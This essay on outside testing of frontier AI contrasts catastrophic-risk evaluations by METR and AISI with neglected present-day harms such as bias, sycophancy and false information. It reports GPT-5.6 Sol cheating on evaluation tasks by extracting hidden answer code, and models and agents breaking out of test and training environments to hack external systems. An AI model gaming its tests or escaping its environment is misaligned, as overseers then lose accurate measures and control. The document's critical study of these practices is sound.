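# Catastrophic-risk testing of frontier AI and the present-day harms that outside evaluators are not asked to examine

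## Outside testing of frontier models and the dangers it covers

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the leading versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies that build them test them before release and invite a few outside organisations to test them too. Most of these outside tests look for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting or improving without human control. AI ethics scholars and civil-society groups object that harms AI systems already cause, such as bias and false information, get no comparable examination. Defenders of the focus on catastrophe answer that other laws and testers handle those harms better, while a third group wants to expand the outside tests to cover some of them.

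### Who does the testing

The developer tests a model first, and outsiders then add to its results or check its methods. Some outsiders work for governments, chiefly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others work for non-profits such as METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, or for specialist groups such as Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their overseers. Contractors supply expertise in fields like virology and network security. Academics also test frontier models, often through the same interface that customers use. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and that some decline. METR accepts access and computing credits but no payment.

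The developer agrees to an invited evaluation, which often takes place before release, and may give the tester access to versions of the model that the public never sees. An uninvited tester works from the public product, through a paid interface or downloadable weights, and so can begin only after release. METR does both kinds of evaluation. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model reports, of which three are labeled "No company involvement". All three concern Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

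A tester who accepts an invitation gives up some freedom to publish. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI has released, outside testers must submit their papers for written approval, and anything an unreleased model produces is confidential. One excerpt exempts non-commercial research on the public version, the only version available to uninvited testers.

Outsiders sometimes review a developer's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them, then asked outsiders to criticise the method. Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated the experiment.

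### One invited test, from topic to system card

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer of 2026, shows the usual steps in order.

OpenAI sets the topics for outside testing. It seeks independent evaluations in what it calls key capability and risk areas, such as biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers do not share). Outside teams then choose their own methods for assessing a particular capability. An assessor who wanted to use the same access to test for, say, discrimination in hiring advice would presumably have to persuade OpenAI to widen the invitation. METR had no reason to try, since its own field, autonomy and automated AI research, matched OpenAI's list.

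METR (2026) then signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and received both the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, along with the model's unedited reasoning, a technical set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's own findings. In a separate post, METR (2026) describes sorting what it knows from such access into six levels of confidentiality.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400)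 if those attempts are excluded. METR considered none of these estimates robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff then reviewed and approved the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. It adds that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

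Outside test results may finally appear in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI summarizes outside evaluations in its cards only "where possible and relevant", according to its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rates the model "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for self-improvement. METR's published conclusion is consistent with the self-improvement rating but doesn't establish it, because High is a lower threshold than Critical.

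OpenAI had chosen the subject of these tests long before METR began them. Self-improvement is one of three "tracked categories" in the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities.

### How a named danger becomes a test

A safety framework is a developer's published policy naming the dangers it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of capability. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published theirs, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. The counts below are based on its summary of each policy.

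| Danger | Frameworks that name it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 (all except Cohere) |
| Cyberattack | 10 (all except Naver and Cohere; Cohere lists malware) |
| Autonomy, automated AI research or loss of control | 8 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 (Google DeepMind, NVIDIA) |
| Discrimination | 2 (Cohere, NVIDIA) |
| False information | 0 |
| Harm to workers | 0 |

The categories are a little looser than they look in the table. For example, xAI proposes tests of sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not) and honesty, but classifies both under loss of control. Its threshold for release is a lying rate below 50% on the honesty test.

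Two of the twelve companies have since changed their policies a good deal. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of its risk reports. METR's two published reviews of the August risk report deal with automated research and misalignment. OpenAI has added a second framework for models that fall under the EU AI Act, whose code of practice also counts harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting its first framework in August after an unreleased model got into external systems during an internal cyber test.

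A capability threshold makes a danger testable by stating it as a claim that is either true or false of a given model. OpenAI's High threshold is that a model can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. For two launches in 2025, OpenAI examined that claim by giving specialists a model that refuses nothing. The specialists tried their own biological scenarios and scored how much the answers would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a similar approach. Staff at the UK institute map the path from a capability to a harm and look for the point on that path that should trigger action. They hope eventually to fix in advance which test results would count as crossing it.

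OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. When GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cyberattack in September 2026, OpenAI tightened the model's isolation, encrypted saved copies of it and began monitoring everything it did internally. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for bias, however severe.

### Why these dangers and not others

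OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind such criteria most clearly. Older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, but that method fails when the first accident is global or irreversible.

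This argument is strong in the case of an engineered pathogen. But by the same criteria, a common, serious and well-measured harm can be left off the list because it is familiar or because someone can correct it afterwards. Biased advice to a job-seeker would probably be left off for both reasons. Stelling and colleagues also found that the frameworks fall short on their own terms, since most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has yet named.

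The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covered persuasion. The highest threshold for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, saying it did not fit the framework's criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes this statement and accepts that persuasion calls for a response from society at large, but says this does not excuse OpenAI from tracking it.

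The British government's first list, published in a paper before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, was broader still, covering misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government launched at the summit, took up all three. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) lists societal impacts alongside weapons and cyberattack as a subject for testing before release, with Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, in charge. Societal impacts were still on the list that October. By then AISI had explained that it looked for the greatest potential for harm, areas where a government has special expertise, and work that others were not already doing. It used these criteria to set priorities. It did not claim that the other harms were impossible to test, and it had already tried one such test.

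The institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It has continued to study persuasion, sycophancy and chatbots' answers to voters, but its 2026 posts on particular new models concern cyberattacks and misbehaving agents.

### Four present-day harms

Much of the dispute over what outsiders should examine concerns four harms.

Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or portrays people according to sex, race, class or another group trait. AISI tested for it by having a model act as a teenager's friend and recommend a career. When the model was told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, it suggested diplomat 93% of the time and historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. AISI presented this result at the 2023 summit as a demonstration and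 did not claim it was robust research, so it is better evidence that such a test is feasible than it is of how biased models are in general.

Manipulation of users means influencing what people believe, feel or do in ways that get around their judgement or work against their interests. Sycophancy is the everyday form. For example, a user excitedly describes a plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the chatbot matches the excitement and calls the plan sound. AISI has found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is. Developers do some related testing themselves. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI included its own evaluations of mental-health conversations and, for the first time, a dedicated set for users under 18.

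False information covers untrue statements that a model presents to users as fact and untrue material that it produces for others to spread. In an example of the second kind, AISI asked a model to invent a user for a simulated social network. The persona was highly convincing, and AISI judged that someone could produce thousands more with very little effort and use them for disinformation.

Harm to workers is damage to the pay, conditions or health of people who help build AI systems or work alongside them. An annotator who reads descriptions of violence all day to help train a model to refuse requests for them may be harmed without ever using the product. Developers' documents say little about these workers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on crowd workers in its introduction, but Anthropic grouped its conclusions about release under autonomy and weapons. In Stanford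 CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI disclosed neither the main sources of its new human-made training data nor the instructions it gives those sources. Without knowing the sources, an outsider would not know whose working conditions to examine.

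## The critics' case that harms already happening go unexamined

Critics objected to the narrowness of outside testing from the start. In *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute recalls pointing out before the Bletchley summit of November 2023 that "AI safety" had no agreed meaning. The institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, wanted the term to cover every kind of harm that AI systems cause, from a single failure to damage across a whole society. Civil-society delegates who attended the summit then issued a joint communiqué asking governments to prioritize regulating well-established harms. In a later open letter, European groups made a similar complaint about the EU's legal definition of systemic risk.

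These statements rest on four arguments, about priority, power, credibility and expertise. The arguments have different premises, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

### Harm on record and harm in prospect

Outside testing is scarce. If harms that people have already suffered should take priority over harms that may never happen, then testers should start with discrimination, false information and the treatment of workers, and examine the risk of engineered pandemics later, or not at all.

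Emily Bender (2024), in *"AI safety" is AI hype*, takes the second option. Bender is a linguist who wrote the book *The AI Con* with the sociologist Alex Hanna, and her essay appeared in the newsletter of their podcast. She criticizes a report commissioned by the US government that warned of an "extinction-level" threat and suggested possible prison terms for people who publish the weights of powerful models. Bender objects that the report treats the weights as dangerous but ignores the theft of creative work, the exploitation of the workers who clean up model output, and the pollution of public information. She calls the safety risks "imaginary". She argues that people who fear AI-assisted weapons must suppose that a language model is far more useful to an attacker than a search engine or a library, and that those who fear loss of control must suppose that the model is about to become conscious.

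It was reasonable in early 2024 to doubt that models could help attackers, but it is much harder now. OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.6 on biological and chemical risk implies that at least one model can. Critics who think OpenAI is boasting need not accept the rating, but an outside test is the way to check it. The evidence on cyberattacks does not depend on ratings, or on whether a machine can be conscious. During 2026, agents from leading developers got out of their training environments and hacked into external websites, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

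The same report cites Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, as saying that talk of unproven threats pushes aside present problems, including hacking incidents. Critics and developers therefore both list cyberattacks as a concern, and the argument that present harms should come first can't count against testing for them, though an attack on a catastrophic scale remains conjecture.

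Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a more careful version of the argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists rank them. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions, and they multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. If the size of human extinction includes every future generation, a 1% chance of it outweighs any harm confined to the present, including violations of human rights.

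Loi and colleagues have two main complaints about this calculation. The 1% comes from polling experts and, unlike the odds of a coin toss, can't be checked by repeated trials. They also suspect that the method favours dangers that arise through a short, easily modelled chain of events. Rights violations might erode democracy, eroded democracies might fail to cooperate, and that failure might leave humanity unable to handle some later threat, but longtermists give chains like this much less attention. Loi and colleagues concede that showing how common such a bias is would take empirical research.

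These are fair objections to longtermism, but testing for catastrophic risks can be justified without it. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic would kill eight million people, about one in a thousand of those alive today, and that releasing a certain model would raise the chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. The expected toll of the release would be 8,000 deaths, counting only people alive today. The objection that the probabilities are invented still applies, since nobody has observed the 0.1 figure either, but testing is one of the few ways to make such an estimate less arbitrary.

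A defender can best answer the argument from priority by granting that documented harms matter but arguing that testing before release should focus on dangers that can't be reversed. A developer can correct biased career advice after release but can't undo an engineered pandemic. The period before release is short, and during it testers may have a model without safeguards and the developer can still hold the model back.

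This is a sound defence of the order of testing, but it gives no reason to leave bias untested after release, and the delay harms teenagers who take bad advice in the meantime. It also depends on testing capacity being scarce, which is doubtful for some harms. AISI's test of career advice, for example, did not need a virologist or a model without safeguards.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

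Testing whether a model is safe requires first deciding which harms count and how many are acceptable. Engineers can estimate the harms, but deciding what is acceptable is political. Developers and organisations close to them have largely made that decision for frontier models by writing the safety frameworks. Critics conclude that the people AI might harm should have made the decision instead.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) offers some evidence that companies shape the tests. Its researchers reviewed the published literature and, between January and April 2024, interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, evaluation companies, academic laboratories and civil society. They concluded that current evaluations seem to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the interests of the public or regulators. Companies could choose which tests to run, and evaluators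 with no existing relationship with a company had limited access. Interviewees also said that results did not always change a company's decision to release a model.

*Safety first?*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published two months before the study, suggests that commercial incentives lead the big developers to test performance and to prioritize testing for failures that could damage their reputation over failures that might do society more harm.

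Sixteen interviews can show that informed people held this view in early 2024, when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were leading models, but not how much of the testing fit it then or fits it now. The institute's evidence supports the claim that companies choose what to test to suit themselves, but it does less to explain why they would choose catastrophic risks. A chatbot that insults an ethnic group embarrasses its maker within hours, so a company guarding its reputation would presumably test for bias before it tested for pathogens.

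Loi and colleagues, writing for AlgorithmWatch, explain this neglect by arguing that companies are comfortable worrying about superintelligence because the risk threatens no near-term revenue. Profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it wipes out humanity. Emotional manipulation of users, by contrast, is a problem with a product already on sale. This argument was more persuasive in September 2025 than it is now. A year later, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, ABC News reported, and such a pause costs money immediately.

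The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, gives the fullest treatment of the question of power. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take their standard from Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk calculation who worked as an engineer on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr separated *risk tolerance*, the risk a society will bear, from a *risk threshold*, the exposure above which someone must act. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought technologists in a democracy should only supply the estimates, and he saw giving experts the power to decide as a sign of autocracy.

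By this standard the safety frameworks look odd. xAI, for example, set its own limit on how often a model may lie.

Starr also described two ways of counting harm. *Societal risk* is the probability of a single event that kills many people, while *individual risk* is one person's chance of dying in a given year. Someone who thinks in terms of individuals will find it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. Starr observed that autocracies and armies rely heavily on societal risk, while democracies use a mixture. The developers' lists of dangers consist almost entirely of societal risks. Losing one's savings because a chatbot flattered a bad plan would count only as an individual risk. Starr's distinction gives critics a principled reason to ask for both kinds of test, but not to drop the tests for catastrophe.

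Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and "AI safety" organisations took over deciding how much risk is tolerable by claiming that the United States is in an AI arms race with China and that AI could end humanity. Lesser risks look worth taking when compared with stakes that large. They call the result "safety revisionism", in which people in AI have borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use) but dropped the engineering requirements that went with them.

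Khlaaf and Myers West worry about unreliable AI in the armed forces and critical infrastructure, so they fault the frontier tests on national security, the subject the tests' defenders are most comfortable with. An army that depends on a system with unpredictable failures may make deadly mistakes, and an adversary may exploit the system's weaknesses. In its summary of the paper, the AI Now Institute calls capability evaluations and red-teaming a weak substitute for the established military practice of testing whether a system is fit for a particular purpose. An invited test might find that a model can't help a novice make nerve gas, but an officer still wouldn't know whether to trust the same model to tell a barracks from a school.

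A defender can accept that point and answer that testing whether a model could help an attacker is separate from, and compatible with, testing whether a soldier can rely on it. An army can run its own acceptance trials whatever METR or AISI publishes. The historical claim has also weakened. Khlaaf and Myers West present fear of extinction and rivalry with China as joint excuses for rushing AI into use, but in September 2026 the two were used to support opposite policies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for AI development to slow down, as Huo (2026) reported on 12 September in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*. President Trump, who wanted no new regulation, dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax designed to help China.

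#### Responses to the warnings of September 2026

Critics saw the executives' warnings as a new example of developers writing the rules. Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", included a three-part plan for regulating the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but asks why the leading company should set the pace. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and estimated its potential market at $30 trillion.

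Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, told Democracy Now! in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that executives advertise "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. She said they also lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found the timing of the CEOs' warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

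In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies to the suggestion that the warnings are a tactic. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher. He adds that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and that people outside the industry share it.

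But the argument about power does not depend on anyone's sincerity. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, and Lennard sets aside what the executives believe. The researchers in the survey are also technologists, and Starr would have welcomed their estimate of the risk but left elected bodies to decide how much of it to accept.

A more direct answer to the critics is that developers did not write the list of dangers alone. The British government and the EU drew up broader lists than most companies did, and these also gave weapons and cyberattacks a large place. This answer is weaker for the United States, where the federal centre that tests models began as a clearinghouse for voluntary submissions. ABC News reported that OpenAI wants independent auditors to check the laboratories' progress if the government won't regulate. The critics question who would choose what those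 auditors examine.

### What a good result on weapons implies about the product

According to the argument from credibility, a company gains trust when outsiders test its model and report nothing alarming. Few customers, journalists or ministers will look up which dangers the testers examined, so when a team finds that a model gives little help with weapons, some will conclude that the product is safe. The company then gets a reputation for safety on bias and manipulation that it has not earned, even if the weapons test was excellent.

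The Ada Lovelace Institute shows that conclusions can go well beyond what was tested. Government institutes mostly test models rather than products, so they examine GPT-4, for example, but not ChatGPT or a company's app built on GPT-4. A regulator who approves a cancer drug knows roughly who will take it, for what illness and at what dose, and can weigh the benefits against the side effects. A general-purpose model has no such settled use. Its effects depend on the interface, the tools it can reach and how people use it, so a laboratory result provides little evidence about any one product.

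Small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features. The institute warned that government testers were open to a "bait-and-switch", in which they examine one version and billions of people use another. This is a serious difficulty for present-day harms, because a few lines of instructions that an operator adds after the test may determine whether a chatbot encourages a lonely user to depend on it.

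In May 2024, the institute compared the arrangement to a pharmaceutical industry in which drug companies set the testing standards and no regulator can refuse approval. It also noted reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the British institute the early access it had requested. Access has since become more regular, at least for the testers OpenAI invites, but the comparison still holds for who decides what gets tested.

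Testers answer that they never promised a verdict on safety. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* reports that the British institute does not aim to certify any system as safe. METR told readers not to treat its work on GPT-5.6 as formal oversight. With these disclaimers, the testers avoid making a false claim, but they can't control what other people infer, and a company's marketing department has little reason to repeat the disclaimers.

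*Safety first?* offers no evidence on how readers interpret such reports. Someone could find out fairly cheaply by showing parents an outside report on a chatbot's knowledge of weapons and asking whether they would let their children use the chatbot. If many parents took the report as reassurance, the obvious remedy would be to state plainly at the top what it covers. Extra tests would help less than they seem to, because a favourable report on bias could likewise reassure readers about harms it did not examine.

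### Whose knowledge the tests draw on

The last of the four arguments is that a narrow choice of topics tends to perpetuate itself, because testers notice the problems that their training and experience have taught them to notice. A programme on weapons needs virologists and network security experts, so organisations hire them, and they go on to design further tests and advise on what to test next. They are unlikely to recognise a harm that would be obvious to a union organiser, a sociologist or someone who has been refused a loan by an automated system.

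In its July study, the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that affected communities have little part in designing or carrying out evaluations, and that evaluations neglect cultural differences. It also reports that red teams, the groups that attack a system to find its flaws, lack diversity, and that developers struggle to recruit people with relevant expertise. The institute wrote in a May essay that existing methods are particularly bad at assessing AI's effects on minoritised communities.

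A small case from AlgorithmWatch shows what local knowledge can add to testing. Loi and colleagues describe its research on chatbots and false information during regional elections in Germany and a national election in Switzerland. The developers had built safeguards against election misinformation, but these did not reliably recognise regional candidates and so failed to protect them. A tester in San Francisco, unfamiliar with the candidates for a state parliament, might well have tried only the names of national party leaders, seen the safeguards work and moved on.

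Social scientists would also bring different methods. Most current tests put questions to a model and score the answers. The July study describes a broader kind of evaluation that observes people using a system, for example to see how much they rely on its output when it is wrong. Psychologists are more likely than security specialists to propose such an evaluation, though security specialists can run one.

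Defenders reply that evaluators should have the expertise each test requires. A panel of job-seekers can't judge whether a recipe for growing a virus would work, and showing them the recipe would be dangerous. AISI's choice of a neuroscientist to lead its work on societal impacts shows that a testing body can hire outside security if its remit requires it. This defence is right about existing tests, but it doesn't answer the critics' worry about missing ones, because a body of security specialists will probably choose another security subject when it next has the choice.

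The Ada Lovelace Institute wants governments to consider requiring more public participation in creating evaluations. It also suggests keeping some test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. But a test is harder to keep secret when more people help to write it. Communities could perhaps choose the harms and describe what they look like, while a smaller group writes the questions.

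### Scrapping the tests or adding to them

Critics who share these arguments disagree about what should happen to the existing tests. Bender's essay implies that the tests have no purpose, because it treats the danger they look for as imaginary. Gebru takes a similar position, considering the claims of existential risk overblown and wanting companies to answer under existing law for systems that don't work. Critics who hold these views have to dismiss the evidence of what models can now do, and the intrusions of 2026 made that considerably harder.

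For military and other safety-critical uses, Khlaaf and Myers West want to return to the older engineering standards, which require a stated purpose and a level of risk that society has accepted. They don't think a developer's estimate of a model's general capabilities can substitute for those standards.

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but object to who controls it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* grants that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is one of them, and asks why private companies should have so much power over the outcome. Someone who shares this objection could support every weapons test now in use and still want someone other than the developer to commission it.

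AlgorithmWatch and the Ada Lovelace Institute want to add to what exists. Loi and colleagues say that research on long-term safety and work on present accountability could in theory inform each other, but they think this fails when longtermists rank existential risk above everything else. Their proposals include assessments of a system's effect on fundamental rights, which would combine a systematic method with input from a wide range of people.

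The Ada Lovelace Institute considers evaluations worth developing and wants the British institute to test products alongside regulators of sectors such as health or finance. It also wants legal powers to see training data and records of labour practices, which would give outsiders a first look at the treatment of the workers behind a model. *Safety first?* argues that testing means little unless someone can block a release. But two months later, in 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute ranked three uses of evaluations by how workable they were at the time. It put exploratory research first, helping a regulator investigate a particular model or company second, and mandatory testing before release, the use it most wanted, last.

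## The reply that other laws and other testers are better placed

Regulators of employment, lending, health and consumer products existed long before frontier models. Many defenders of narrow testing would leave present-day harms to them, and to the businesses, academics and journalists who see AI in use. The few organisations that developers invite would test only for risks from weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. On this view, outsiders should examine a biased hiring tool, but METR and AISI are the wrong bodies to do it.

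*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes this division of labour as layers, with rules for frontier models on top of older rules for sectors such as housing and consumer protection. The upper layer deals with harms that only the most capable models can cause, which leaves sectoral regulators free to concentrate on what they do best. Keeping the frontier rules narrow and aimed at a few rich companies also limits their cost. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that starting with the frontier is practical because so few firms build these models that a government can oversee them without first hiring a large staff. One practice it would encourage is giving models to the government before release to test for national security risks.

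OpenAI has divided its own work in a similar way. In April 2025 it moved persuasion from its safety framework to its published rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning with its products, and its investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, who studies AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) lists frontier safety, youth safety, workforce changes and deepfakes as separate subjects.

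Governments have reasoned similarly. Under its early criteria, AISI favoured work that others were not already doing, and the drafters of the EU's rules for general-purpose models have given a similar reply.

### California's two subjects

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper for a May 2025 hearing, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models*, distinguishes the two kinds of system most explicitly. Automated decision systems are fairly simple tools that use past data to predict something about a person, such as whether a tenant will pay the rent. Their harms are common and well documented. Frontier models can do a far wider range of things, and the committee called their risks "speculative and remote" for now but possibly catastrophic.

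California legislators wrote separate bills for present-day harms and catastrophic risks. AB 1018, introduced in 2025, covered automated decisions in areas such as employment, health care and criminal justice. It would have given people notice of these decisions, a way to opt out and a right to appeal. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only the most expensive models and aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Both bills provided for third-party auditors. A legislature can therefore keep frontier audits narrow and still have outsiders check for bias, if it passes both laws.

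But the two subjects overlap. The committee's list of frontier-model risks, taken from the International AI Safety Report, includes bias and false content, and its discussion of catastrophic risks begins with manipulation. California law defines an automated decision system as one whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. A frontier model that scores job applications fits that definition.

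### Context, and a model that screens job applicants

Suppose a hospital group buys software to screen applications for a nursing job. The vendor built the software on a frontier model, which it accesses through the developer's paid API. The model scores each application from 0 to 100, and recruiters interview everyone above a cut-off.

This year 400 men and 600 women apply. With a cut-off of 80, the hospital interviews 80 men (20%) and 72 women (12%), so women are interviewed at 60% of the men's rate. With a cut-off of 60, it interviews 240 men (60%) and 348 women (58%), so women are interviewed at 97% of the men's rate. The model and the scores are the same in both cases. The gap depends on the scores, the applicants and the cut-off, and an outside tester of the model doesn't know the applicants or the cut-off.

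| Who tests | What they could measure | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tester of the model | Whether a score changes when only the name, sex or age on an application changes | The vendor's instructions, the real applicants and the cut-off |
| Software vendor | The same thing with its own instructions and scoring scale, and whether irrelevant details affect the score | How each employer sets the cut-off, and how often recruiters overrule the score |
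| Employer | Interview and hiring rates for each group, and how well the people it hires do the job | Other employers' results, and how well the people it rejected would have done |
| Regulator | Patterns across vendors and employers whose records it can demand, and whether a gap is unlawful | Anything it never asks for |

Hiring tools have gone wrong at several of these points. Amazon gave up a screening tool in 2015 after finding that it excluded women. The tool had learned from ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, most of them from men, so the fault came from the company's own records. A tool that scores recorded interviews gave the journalist Hilke Schellmann consistently high marks for reading out an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German, a flaw that a vendor could have found in an afternoon.

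Someone must also decide what counts as fair. Meredith Broussard of New York University, whom the California committee quotes, counts about 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and says that a system is unlikely to satisfy two of them at once. She concludes that everyone should judge similar systems by the same definition. Choosing that definition is more naturally a regulator's job than a tester's. The auditing firm ORCAA also checks whether a legitimate factor explains a gap between groups. If a hospital's hiring tool seems to favour women, for example, the women who applied may have had more experience. The hospital has the records to check this, but an invited tester of the model does not.

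*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues more generally that regulators should ignore benchmark scores and regulate the intended use, because a good score may not carry over to real use. High-risk uses would require human intervention, while users, given suitable warnings, could decide about low-risk uses for themselves.

The argument from context works only if little of the bias comes from the model, or if vendors and employers would notice the part that does. A small employer may not be able to. With 100 applicants in each group and about a fifth of them getting interviews, chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about 6 percentage points, so the employer couldn't distinguish a true gap of 3 points from chance. A model tester who ran 10,000 matched pairs of applications would find the same gap easily. If a hundred hospitals used products built on one model, they could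 all turn away the same kind of person without any of them seeing anything unusual.

A defender also has to explain why context matters less for weapons. Newsom used the argument from context against SB 1047 itself, objecting that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. The best answer is that testers want to know different things about the two dangers. A hospital uses the model in one particular way, so testers need to know how it behaves in that use. To judge the weapons risk, they need to know the most the model can do in any setting, because an attacker can try every interface and phrasing and keep whatever works. A tester of the model has a better chance of estimating this maximum than of guessing a hospital's cut-off.

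### Laws that already apply

An employer who unlawfully rejects women is liable whether the decision came from a manager or a model. The same is largely true of a lender who discriminates, a shop that deceives its customers and a company that mishandles personal data. Some places have added rules for automated systems. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring annual independent audits of automated hiring tools, and firms that specialise in them have formed since.

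When the argument took shape, voluntary testing of frontier models filled a gap in the law on weapons that had no equivalent in hiring or lending. Making nerve gas was a crime, but little law required developers to check whether their models could help someone make it. In 2023 President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their adversarial tests, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. That March, Anthropic pointed out that no rule required frontier companies to have a safety policy or publish their tests.

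The gap is smaller now. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. American federal policy still relies on voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the accord concentrates on independent audits and internal controls and that the country will stick to self-regulation.

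Although the law now addresses severe risks, a defender can still argue that enforcing it takes unusual evidence. A rejected applicant may be able to use hiring figures to show that an employer discriminated, even if no one has examined the model. Nobody can wait for comparable figures on engineered pandemics, because they would exist only after such a pandemic had occurred.

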